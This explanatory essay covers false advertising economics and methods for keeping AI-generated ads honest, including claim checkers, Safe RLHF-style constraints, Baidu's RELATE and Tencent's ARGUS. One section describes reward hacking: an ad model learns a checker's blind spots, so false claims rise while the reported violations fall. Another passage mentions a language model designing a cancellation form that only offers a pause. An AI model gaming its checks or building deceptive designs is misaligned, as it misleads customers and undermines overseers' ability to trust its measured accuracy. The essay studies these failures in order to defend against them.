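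Milgrom and Roberts (1984) turned this idea into a mathematical model, in which a seller can signal the quality of a new product through its opening price and through ads that contain no information. Repeat purchases are crucial to the model. For example, the shop whose customers are worth $80 could spend $50 on advertising for each new customer and still make $30, while a shop whose customers never return would lose $30 on each one. Lavish advertising can therefore signal that the seller expects people to come back.

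Ads optimized for quick sales give buyers much less of this reassurance. If an ad costs $10 per sale, both shops make money on the first purchase, so buyers can't tell them apart by their ad spending.

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when reputation is enough to keep a seller honest. They assumed that no court enforces promises and that managers place no value on honesty for its own sake. They also assumed that customers tell one another everything, so a seller who cheats one buyer loses all future sales at the higher price. The seller stays honest only if the profits from those sales are worth more than the one-time gain from cheating.

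In a simplified example, a good blender costs $30 to make, a shoddy one that looks identical costs $20, and customers buy a new blender every year. Passing off a shoddy blender as a good one saves the maker $10 once but loses the customer's future purchases. At a 10% interest rate, earning $1 per blender every year starting next year is worth $10 today, so the maker has a reason to stay honest only if the price is at least $31. If customers replaced their blenders every ten years, the price would have to be about $46.

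Competition that pushes the price down to $30 would therefore remove the reason to be honest, even if customers were perfectly informed. This is a problem for any argument that competition alone will drive out false ads.

Klein and Leffler also assume that customers know who sold them the product and that a cheat can't start again in the same industry under a new name. These assumptions often fail online. Cheating is also more profitable when new customers arrive who haven't heard about it, or when old ones forget and come back. Reputation also fails to keep a seller honest if everyone knows when the seller will close. A shop that will shut in December has no reason to be honest in December, so customers won't trust it then, which removes its reason to be honest in November, and so on back to the start. An uncertain closing date avoids this problem.

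### Claims that customers can't check even after buying

Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, introduced the term "credence goods" for things whose quality buyers can't judge even after buying them. Buyers can judge wine by tasting it, but car repairs are often credence goods. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* points out that if a mechanic replaces brake shoes too early, the new ones work just as well as if the old ones had been faulty.

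Buyers can check only some of a product's qualities after buying it. They can feel whether a watch case is silicone, but they can't tell whether a breakfast cereal has strengthened a child's immune system. *False Advertising* (Rhodes and Wilson, 2017) reports that Kellogg's paid $5 million for wrongly claiming that its cereals did so. Dannon paid $21 million to 39 US states after misleading customers about the health benefits of its Activia yogurt. Both companies depend on repeat purchases, which evidently didn't prevent the false claims.

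Rhodes and Wilson also describe four versions of the painkiller Nurofen that the manufacturer sold in Australia for specific kinds of pain. They were effectively identical to the normal product but cost twice as much. The painkiller worked, so customers had little reason to feel cheated. The company gained an estimated 45 million Australian dollars and was fined 6 million.

These cases can't show how often established brands deceive people, because they come from a list of companies that regulators caught. Rao and Wang (2015), in *Demand for “Healthy” Products*, used a better design to measure how false claims affect sales, tracking households' purchases of four popular products whose makers had settled charges with the FTC. The advertising changed because of the settlements rather than a shift in demand, which makes the effect of the claims easier to isolate. Rhodes and Wilson cite this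 work among the evidence that false advertising can increase demand.

### False claims that rational buyers believe

Rhodes and Wilson show that false claims can keep working even after buyers learn to expect them. In their model, a single seller knows whether its product is good or bad, and buyers don't. A regulator sets a fine for falsely claiming that the product is good. If the fine is high enough, the seller never lies. If it is very low, a seller with a bad product always lies, so buyers learn nothing from the claim.

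With a moderate fine, a bad seller sometimes lies and charges a high price, and sometimes admits the truth and charges a low one. Suppose half of all sellers are good, and bad ones lie a third of the time. Then three-quarters of the sellers who claim to be good are telling the truth, so buyers are right to take the claim seriously. The other quarter are lying, and they benefit from the trust that honest sellers have earned.

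A higher fine makes false claims rarer but more believable, which can leave buyers worse off because a trusted monopolist can charge more. Rhodes and Wilson find that some false advertising can be best for buyers when low-quality products are still fairly good, but that eliminating it is better when those products are dangerous. *Regulating Product Communication* uses a model with price competition and finds that low fines are always worse than none.

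Lost repeat business could act much like the fine in Rhodes and Wilson's model, since both take money from sellers who lie. If the loss is moderate, some deception could remain in the market permanently, even if buyers are rational. The model's buyers also know how often sellers lie. If new software suddenly made false claims more common, real customers would probably keep trusting ads as much as before for a while.

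### Exaggerated snow at ski resorts

*Wintertime for Deceptive Advertising?* (Zinman and Zitzewitz, 2016) estimates that ski resorts exaggerated new natural snowfall by 12–23%. They did so even though ski resorts seem close to an ideal case for reputation to deter deception. Customers discover within minutes whether the promised snow is there, many could come back, and few resorts open or close in a given year. The study compared resorts' daily snow reports with government data for four seasons, from 2004–05 to 2007–08. The resorts reported an average of 1.40 inches, compared with 1.22 inches in a government model based on satellites and weather stations and 1.08 inches at nearby weather stations.

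A resort might get more snow than the surrounding area, so the study also compared weekends with weekdays. Resorts reported about 22% more new snow on Saturday and Sunday mornings, a difference of 0.24 inches. The government model showed only a 0.07-inch difference, small enough to be due to chance. Exaggeration is probably most profitable on weekends, because more people are free to choose where to ski that morning.

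Many resorts reported snowfall accurately, and those that exaggerated seem to have added an inch or more at a time. Resorts exaggerated less if they offered a money-back guarantee, which typically refunded the day's ticket to anyone who left after one run. This fits the break-even rule, since a resort that gives a refund loses the profit on the first sale as well as later ones. But more honest resorts may also have been more willing to offer guarantees.

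Resorts could exaggerate their weekend snow reports without inventing a number. Some measure snow at several points on the mountain, and Zinman and Zitzewitz suggest that the marketing department might report a mid-mountain figure during the week and the summit figure at weekends. Each figure would be true, but choosing whichever one attracts the most skiers would make the report misleading. The researchers couldn't tell whether resorts did this or just rounded up.

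The study also had no sales data, so it shows that resorts exaggerated but not that they profited from it. In Zinman and Zitzewitz (2012), an earlier version of the paper, data on website visits suggested that skiers were appropriately sceptical of weekend reports. If so, resorts may have gained little from exaggerating. But a resort that stopped on its own could still lose customers, because sceptical skiers would take its accurate report of 5 inches to mean 4.

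Better information seems to have reduced exaggeration more than the prospect of repeat business did. The 2012 version also reports that exaggeration fell sharply after a new iPhone feature let skiers share snow conditions in real time, especially at resorts with better iPhone reception. The larger fall at those resorts makes it less likely that something else was the cause.

Fake reviews damage this kind of protection by corrupting the information customers get from one another. They also hide who is responsible. A resort publishes its snow report under its own name, but in the research on hotel and restaurant reviews that Zinman and Zitzewitz cite, readers can't easily identify the source of a fake review. Klein and Leffler's condition that buyers know whom to punish can therefore fail when a seller misleads customers with fake reviews.

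### How Google measured lost trust

People who see poor ads on Google's search page learn to ignore later ones, as Google's researchers found in *Focus on the Long-Term*. An ordinary A/B test can't easily detect this, because the immediate effect of changing the ads hides the smaller, slower change in people's habits. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains how the researchers separated the two effects.

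In the experiments, one group of users got a new ad setting and another kept the old one, usually for about three months. Both groups then saw the same ads, so any remaining difference in how often they clicked had to come from what they had learned earlier.

To track the learning over time, they added a third group, drawn afresh each day from users who normally saw the old setting. Each day, this group and the long-term group both saw the new setting, but only the long-term group had seen it regularly before. In ten such experiments, users' willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level. *Focus on the Long-Term* attributes the change to the quality of the ads people had seen or clicked, measured by the ads' relevance and the quality of the pages they led to.

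Google acted on these results. In 2011 it changed its ad auction to give more weight to users' satisfaction after a click. It also halved the number of ads on its mobile pages over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business.

This is strong evidence that poor ads have a delayed cost, and that a company can measure it. It is weaker evidence about false claims, because an ad that repeats a lie from the seller's page can still look relevant. Hohnhold and colleagues also found the effects of user interface changes much harder to predict, so the method may not work as well for dark patterns.

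Google had good reason to do this work, because it loses money when people stop clicking on its search ads. A single shop has almost no such reason. If its ads make up one in 10,000 of those a person sees, it bears roughly one ten-thousandth of the loss when that person stops trusting ads in general. Klein and Leffler similarly argue that when customers can't identify individual sellers, one seller's bad products reduce sales for the whole industry.

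Even a platform may not lose much user time by showing deceptive ads. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) had 1,810 Facebook users install a browser extension, which hid 82% of ads for some of them. This increased the time they spent on Facebook by only 6%, which suggests that annoyance with ads drives few people away. The experiment doesn't show that people tolerate being misled, because it changed the number of ads and how Facebook targeted them, not their honesty.

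### What the ad system never counts

Sellers can have a strong interest in honesty that never affects their ads. Suppose the shop whose customers are worth $80 each tests an honest ad that brings in 30 customers and a misleading one that brings in 33. The honest ad is worth $2,400 to the shop, while the misleading one is worth only $660 because its customers bring no profit after their first purchase. But if the system records only first-purchase profit, it compares $600 with $660 and keeps the misleading ad.

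An ad system with a seven-day attribution window doesn't count purchases made after those seven days, so it optimizes each sale as if the shop were about to close. Klein and Leffler argue that a known last day of business destroys a seller's incentive to be honest. Under such a system, their argument applies even to a business that may plan to operate for decades.

Refunds also often go uncounted because the shop's accounts show that a customer returned a watch case, but not necessarily which of five ads persuaded them to buy it.

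Some sellers have little repeat business to lose. A shop selling wedding dresses or a one-off gadget may get few repeat orders even if it treats everyone well, so its best protection is what customers tell other people. Better measurement wouldn't change much for a seller who plans to disappear and return under another name, and it could even help that seller find the most profitable lie.

### Training on customer lifetime value

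Customer lifetime value is the total profit a seller expects from a customer, including later purchases. In value-based bidding, an advertiser tells the platform how much different sales are worth, and the platform's software bids more for the more valuable ones. An advertiser could report lifetime value instead of the value of the first sale, and a developer could use the same figure as the reward for training a model to write ads.

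The published ad-writing systems from Meta, Alibaba and Baidu don't show whether repeat business makes deception unprofitable, because even *RELATE*, which rewards conversions, doesn't measure whether customers come back. The closest experimental evidence is the simulated marketplace of Yang and colleagues, but the merchants there became more honest in response to a prompt, and training on delayed rewards could work differently.

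Because actual lifetime value takes years to observe, a system would normally have to predict it, which can bring the original problem back. If the prediction depends only on a customer's location, device and first order, it will assign $80 to every customer, whether or not the ad deceived them. The system would then value the honest ad at $2,400 and the misleading one at $2,640. The misleading ad keeps its 10% advantage and now appears better in the long run.

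The prediction therefore has to take into account the ad itself or early signs that the customer is unhappy. Hohnhold and colleagues did something similar at Google when they used its slow experiments to build a model that predicts long-term effects from short-term measurements. But each experiment supplied only one data point, so they had very little data.

A small shop would struggle to collect enough data to tell whether a misleading ad reduces repeat purchases. Suppose 20% of customers who saw an honest ad buy again, compared with 15% of those who saw a misleading one. Detecting this difference reliably would take about 900 buyers for each version. At three purchases per 1,000 impressions, that means 300,000 impressions per version, followed by months of waiting for repeat orders. If shops shared their repeat-order data, a large platform could combine it and learn, for example, that false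 claims about materials reduce repeat orders.

Even training on accurate customer lifetime values would discourage only the lies that customers discover. A system trained this way might stop calling plastic cases silicone but continue to write that a tea supports the immune system, because buyers can't tell whether it does and keep ordering it. Over many rounds of training, false claims could become less common and the remaining ones harder to detect.

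### When trapped customers look loyal

With subscriptions, a high lifetime value can result from exploitation. Suppose an honest ad for a meditation app wins 50 subscribers who each pay $10 a month for eight months, bringing in $4,000. A second ad doesn't mention that the free trial renews automatically. It wins the same 50 people and another 50 who want only the trial, which costs the company $5 for each of them.

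If people can cancel with one click, the extra 50 leave before paying anything. The second ad is then worth $3,750, and a system trained on lifetime value would not choose it. If cancelling requires a phone call during office hours, and the extra 50 take three months on average to cancel, they pay $1,500 in total. The second ad is then worth $5,250, about 31% more than the honest one.

Making cancellation harder has made the ad's omission profitable, even though the ad is the same. A system that could redesign both the ad and the cancellation page might find this combination without anyone looking for it. Language models already produce designs that such a system could test. In an earlier experiment, one produced a cancellation form whose only option was to pause the membership.

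Gambling raises a similar problem even when the casino doesn't make it hard to leave. A casino's most valuable customers may include people who can't stop, so training an ad system on lifetime value would reward it for finding more of them. Training it on first deposits would at least reduce the extra reward for finding an addict rather than someone who bets once a year.

A company could reduce these problems by changing what it counts as value. It could exclude subscription payments for months when the customer never opened the app, and any payment made after the customer first tried to cancel. In the meditation example, if the extra 50 people never used the app after the trial, the second ad's value would fall back to $3,750, and the honest ad would again have the higher value. The company would have to accept lower reported profits from customers who are still paying.

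## Claim checks and constraints on generated ads

A company that wants honest ads can check the claims itself rather than rely only on customers to discover false ones. It can limit the facts the model works from, check each draft, penalize false claims in training, block bad ads at review, and watch for refunds and complaints after the sale.

### Limiting the writer to the seller's facts

An ad generator that can use only words from a seller's list of selling points can't call a watch case silicone unless the list includes "silicone". *Design Your Ad* (Xu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that comes close to this restriction, developed with the Chinese online retailer JD.com. The system generates an ad's image and text together, with instructions to write the text using only words from the list. The researchers also used a language model to remove training examples whose text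 went beyond the selling points.

Such cleaning is useful because people who write ads often know things that the data leaves out. *Generating Faithful and Salient Text from Multimodal Data* (2024) used house listings from Melbourne and clothing ads from a Chinese shopping site, and found a lot of unsupported information in both. Much of it may have been true, since an estate agent has usually seen the house. But a model trained to imitate these ads learns to add such details without any evidence for them.

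Human reviewers checked Xu and colleagues' ads for 500 products and passed 98.2% of the texts as accurate and readable. Small errors could be enough for rejection. In the paper's examples, one text changed "Smart Eye Care Mode" to "Blue Light Protection", and another said that a sealant "Permanently Resists Discoloration" when the original said only "Resists Discoloration". Only an instruction restricted the models, so they could still add words.

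Three general-purpose models given similar instructions passed 97.0% to 99.6% of the time, so the special training doesn't seem to have made the text more accurate. The list and the instruction probably account for most of the accuracy, although the researchers didn't test leaving them out. They also didn't have reviewers check the personalized ads, which the system adapts to each user's past clicks. They didn't run a live test, and the system is too slow to write ads in real time.

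The list comes from the seller. If the seller lists a plastic case as silicone, the system will repeat the false claim, so a platform would still need independent evidence for important claims.

A stricter method is to keep the model from writing names and numbers at all. *Natural Language Generation for Advertising* describes systems that write a placeholder where a name should go, and ordinary software then replaces it with the real name. A shop could do the same with prices and stock levels, so the model couldn't invent them.

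### Checking each draft

After a model drafts an ad, a second model can compare the ad's claims with the product data. This finds claims that the data doesn't support, whether or not they are true.

Checkers differ greatly in how readily they flag text. In *HARPO*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a checker at Huawei and compared it with other models on several kinds of text. The texts most similar to ads were written from structured data, such as a table of attributes. On these, their checker caught 77% of the texts that contained something unsupported, and 92% of its warnings were correct. DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model, caught 99.8%, but only 66% of its warnings were correct.

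Suppose a system writes a million ads, of which 2%, or 20,000, are false. A checker that catches 90% of the false ads removes 18,000 and leaves 2,000. If it never rejects an accurate ad, false ads make up about 0.2% of those that remain.

The company won't run all of these ads equally, though. Suppose the accurate ads have an average click-through rate (CTR) of 3.0% and the false ones 3.3%, and the rates within each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. If the company keeps the 10,000 ads with the highest CTR, about 185 of them (1.9%) will be false, almost the same share as before the check. Among the top 1,000, the share is about 3.6%.

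The checker is still well worth having, because without it about 17% of the top 10,000 ads would be false. But its 0.2% figure applies to the ads that entered the test, and customers mostly see the winners. A company should check the winners again, preferably with people or a different model, since the same checker would probably miss the same errors. At one minute per ad, checking 10,000 winners takes about 170 hours, while checking all one million ads would take almost 17,000.

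### Setting a limit on violations in training

A penalty during training can reduce the number of false ads a model writes, whereas a filter discards them afterward. The simplest way to include such a penalty is to add up several rewards with fixed weights. *Towards Faithful Industrial RAG* (2026), which describes a system that answers questions about advertising, gives safety and the avoidance of made-up content twice as much weight as style.

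It is hard to know in advance what weight will be enough. Developers can instead choose how many violations they will accept and let the training process find the penalty. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, did this to make a chatbot's answers less harmful. Applied to ads, the problem is:

maximize E[reward] subject to E[violations] ≤ d

Here E means the average over the ads the model writes, and d is the limit. If each false ad counts as one violation, d = 0.01 allows one false ad in 100. The Lagrangian form of the problem replaces the limit with a penalty:

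L = E[reward] − λ × (E[violations] − d), where λ ≥ 0

The multiplier λ (lambda) is the price of a violation, measured in units of reward. Training alternates between changing the model to increase L and changing λ. When violations are above the limit, λ rises, and when they are below it, λ falls. Dai and colleagues track a moving average of recent violations and use this rule:

new ln λ = old ln λ + α × λ × (E[violations] − d)

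The number α sets how fast λ changes, and using the logarithm keeps λ positive.

In the earlier example of retraining with a KL penalty, misleading texts received 0.5 more reward than honest ones, and training raised their share from 2% to 75%. Suppose there is a 1% limit on misleading texts and a perfect checker. With λ at 0.2, training would still produce 29% misleading texts, so λ would rise. With λ at 0.7, the share would be only about 0.3%, so λ would fall. λ would settle at about 0.57, where the share is 1%.

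The penalty λ has to be slightly higher than the 0.5 that a misleading text gains. If the model found a more profitable lie, λ would rise to match, whereas a fixed penalty might become too small. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) nevertheless uses a fixed penalty instead of the adjustable multiplier. Companies that can't retrain their model can use the method in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), which makes the same trade-off between reward and violations while the model is writing.

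### Why an average limit permits false ads

A 1% limit on false ads allows 10,000 in a million, even if they are all for the same kind of product. If 1% of the ads are for food supplements, every supplement ad could be false. The limit is also based on the number of ads rather than impressions. If the false ads win more often and the platform shows each one five times as much as the other ads, they will make up almost 5% of what people see.

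Dai and colleagues originally wanted every answer to be safe. They switched to requiring safety on average because reinforcement learning (RL) can't easily guarantee anything about every possible answer.

Averages cause a further problem when the checker gives scores instead of counting violations. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, give an example with two answers, where a score above zero means unsafe. If one answer scores −10 and the other 5, the average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero even though the second answer is unsafe. In the same way, an extremely cautious mattress ad could offset a false supplement ad.

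Their solution is to count every score below zero as zero. This raises the example's average to 2.5, which is over the limit. They tested this on a model that already met the limit on the average score, although nearly half its answers were unsafe. Training with the ordinary limit did not make the model any safer, while training with their version reduced the number of unsafe answers.

Other researchers have addressed different weaknesses of the average. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that the ordinary method doesn't guarantee that the finished model meets the limit, and offers one that guarantees this with a chosen probability. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) compares the whole range of harm scores with that of a reference model, because an average can hide rare, severe cases. This would matter for ads, where one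 false claim that a supplement treats cancer can do more harm than a thousand false claims about watch cases. None of these methods has a published test on ads, and all depend on a checker that recognizes the violation.

### What happened when Baidu rewarded conversions

*RELATE*, Baidu's ad-writing system whose reward includes conversions, starts from a similar constrained problem: maximize the conversion rate while keeping quality and diversity above minimum levels. The researchers considered this too hard to solve directly at scale, so they turned the minimums into rewards and combined all the rewards into one score. An ad can therefore make up for lower quality by being very persuasive.

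The quality reward covers length, format, relevance, correctness and risk control, where risk control penalizes exaggerated or misleading claims. The researchers used 400,000 search ads and added the rewards one at a time. The table shows results after 150 training steps. The conversion rate is a model's prediction of how often showing the ad leads to a conversion, and the content score combines correctness, relevance and risk control.

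| Rewards used | Predicted conversion rate | Content score |
|---|---|---|
| Length and format | 0.128% | 0.881 |
| The same, plus conversions | 0.450% | 0.658 |
| The same, plus diversity | 0.320% | 0.621 |
| The same, plus content quality | 0.184% | 0.935 |
| Full *RELATE*, with penalties aimed at specific words | 0.203% | 0.939 |

When the researchers added the conversion reward, the content score fell by a quarter. This is some of the most direct evidence that training an ad-writing model for sales as well as clicks can make its ads worse. The drop doesn't show how many ads became false, because a lower score could also mean less relevant ads. Rewarding content quality raised the score above its level before the conversion reward was added.

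In a live test, the full system's conversion rate was 9.19% higher than Baidu's older ad writer's. Its ads also passed Baidu's automated compliance screening 94.0% of the time, compared with 73.0% for the older system and 82.7% for a more recent one. So a model that is better overall can improve both compliance and conversions. But the screening only checks for breaches of advertising rules, and a plausible invention like "silicone" might not break any rule the software can detect.

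### How training teaches a model the checker's blind spots

With a combined score, a false ad can still get the highest score if it sells well enough. Yu and colleagues avoid this by rewarding good writing only when their checker finds no unsupported claims. With this method, a small Qwen model's rate of unsupported answers on one test fell from 3.29% to 1.02%, while its creative writing score rose from 17.0% to 27.5%.

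However, Yu and colleagues used their own checker both to train the model and to measure the result. In tests against human labels, that checker missed 28% of the faulty texts overall. Part of the measured improvement may therefore come from the model learning to make errors that the checker misses, rather than becoming more accurate. They acknowledge that passing the check doesn't guarantee that a text is free of unsupported claims.

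The retraining example shows how bad this can get. Suppose a checker catches 90% of its false texts, and each text caught loses 1 point.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| False texts the checker catches | 1.8% | 0.01% |
| False texts the checker misses | 0.2% | 23% |
| All false texts | 2% | 23% |

False claims are more than 11 times as common after training. The penalty still helps, since without it the share of false texts would be 75%, but the checker now reports almost no false claims. It caught 90% of false texts before training and now catches fewer than one in 2,000. A limit enforced with an adjustable multiplier, λ, has the same weakness, because λ responds only to the violations that the checker reports.

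A model can learn to exploit the checker's mistakes without understanding the checker. If it happens to write that a case "feels like silicone", and the checker accepts this but rejects "made of silicone", training will favour the first phrase. A company can reduce the problem by regularly adding the model's latest errors to the checker's training data. The company should also have people check a random sample of ads, and keep some of their judgments out of training so that it can measure accuracy against judgments the model hasn't learned to satisfy.

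### Reviewing ads before they run

Companies reviewed generated ads before large language models were common. In *Query-Variant Advertisement Text Generation with Association Knowledge* (2020), human reviewers looked for fake and misleading text and accepted 85.8% of the ads. Ads from *CREATER* (2022), an Alibaba system trained on click data, went through a risk-control step before they were shown.

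*ARGUS* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer review system at the Chinese technology company Tencent. It addresses a common problem: when rules change, ads labelled acceptable in the past may break the new ones. To correct the old labels, one model acts as a prosecutor and argues that an ad breaks the rules, while another acts as a defender and looks for an innocent reading. A third model, the umpire, looks up the relevant rules and decides. In harder cases, a fourth role, the skeptic, explains what seems suspicious about the ad.

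One ad promised to teach the core formulas of six years of school maths in 15 days. The prosecutor called this a typical false claim, while the defender called it a rhetorical description of an efficient method. The umpire ruled against the ad.

The debates take place during training and provide the reward for a smaller model, which then reviews new ads. The trained model caught 84% of the ads that broke the new rules, but only 70% when the debates had no prosecutor. Removing the defender reduced the share of its warnings that were correct from 80% to 68%.

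The dataset contained 680,700 ads, of which 480,000 were acceptable. One of the new rules covers high-pressure selling, including fake countdowns and false stock limits. *ARGUS* caught 88.5% of these violations, and 83.4% of its warnings were correct. Ji and colleagues also tested it on 2,000 ads that used tricks such as blurred images and words replaced by homophones. It still caught 78% of violations, while an ordinary fine-tuned model fell from 71% to 44%. These results are encouraging, but an ad writer trained against *ARGUS* might discover tricks that the researchers didn't think of.

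In live use, ads go through a basic screening and then the *ARGUS* model, and people check a sample. In a test on a small part of Tencent's traffic, the rate of missed violations fell from 1.42% to 0.92%, and the rate of wrongly flagged ads fell slightly, from 0.35% to 0.32%. The share of ads handled without a person rose from 68.5% to 76.2%. This is good evidence that automated review can improve without blocking honest advertisers more often. Ji and colleagues didn't report clicks or sales, and the system doesn't yet cover video.

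### Watching refunds and complaints

Customers discover some false claims only when the product arrives. In the earlier example, customers returned 20% of the products sold with a misleading ad and 5% of those sold with an honest one. A shop would need about 75 purchases from each ad to detect this difference reliably. At three purchases per 1,000 impressions, that means about 25,000 impressions per ad.

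A system with a million variants could never test each one this way. It could monitor the few that perform best, or combine results from all the ads that make the same claim. If 500 ads describe a case as silicone and each sells two, the shop has 1,000 purchases to learn from. The shop would have to record which claims each buyer saw, and it would learn about a problem only after misleading some customers. Refunds and complaints are therefore most useful for finding errors in the product data and the checker, so that the same claim doesn't get through again.

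### Accurate claims that still mislead

Claim checks work on what an ad says, so they are much weaker against what it leaves out or implies.

| Ad | What makes it misleading | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| "Survives a two-metre drop!" | It passed the test on carpet but broke on concrete | A record of the test conditions |
| "First month free" | The subscription then renews at $30 a month | A list of facts the ad must include |
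| "You'll regret missing this" | It creates pressure without making a checkable claim | A rule against high-pressure wording |
| "Only 3 left" | This was true in the morning, but the shop restocked at noon | Live stock data each time the ad appears |

Limiting a model to verified selling points could make omissions more common. A seller's list won't normally include the renewal price or the fact that a case scratches easily, so a model that follows its instructions can't mention either. If optimization then picks the most attractive points for each reader, every claim can be true while the overall impression gets less accurate. The list should include the important drawbacks, and the system should require each ad to mention some of them.

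*ARGUS* has a rule against false claims of limited stock, but it judges only an ad's image and text. A shop with three items left and a shop with 500 could submit identical ads, and the model would have to treat them alike.

### What accuracy costs in clicks and sales

Most of the published estimates of how much accuracy reduces predicted clicks or conversions come from Baidu, and they vary widely. In *RELATE*, the version with all the rewards had a predicted conversion rate 37% lower than the version without the content reward, but still well above that of the model trained only on length and format. The reductions were smaller in Baidu's other two systems. The headline writer kept about three-fifths of its gain in predicted clicks, and the last revision by the search-ad writer hardly lowered the predicted click-through rate.

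All three are predictions, so some of the lost clicks and conversions may be reward-model error. No company has published a live test of the same ad writer with and without its accuracy constraint, which would show how many clicks and conversions are actually lost.

Filtering could reduce clicks only slightly because generated ads are so cheap. In the example with a million ads, suppose the company switches to a much stricter checker that catches 99% of the false ads but also rejects half of the accurate ones. It can still choose its top 10,000 from about 490,000 ads. The share of false ads among those chosen falls from 1.9% to 0.3%, while their average CTR falls from about 3.80% to 3.72%, a loss of about 2% of the clicks. A checker this strict would be disastrous for a platform if it rejected half of the honest advertisers.
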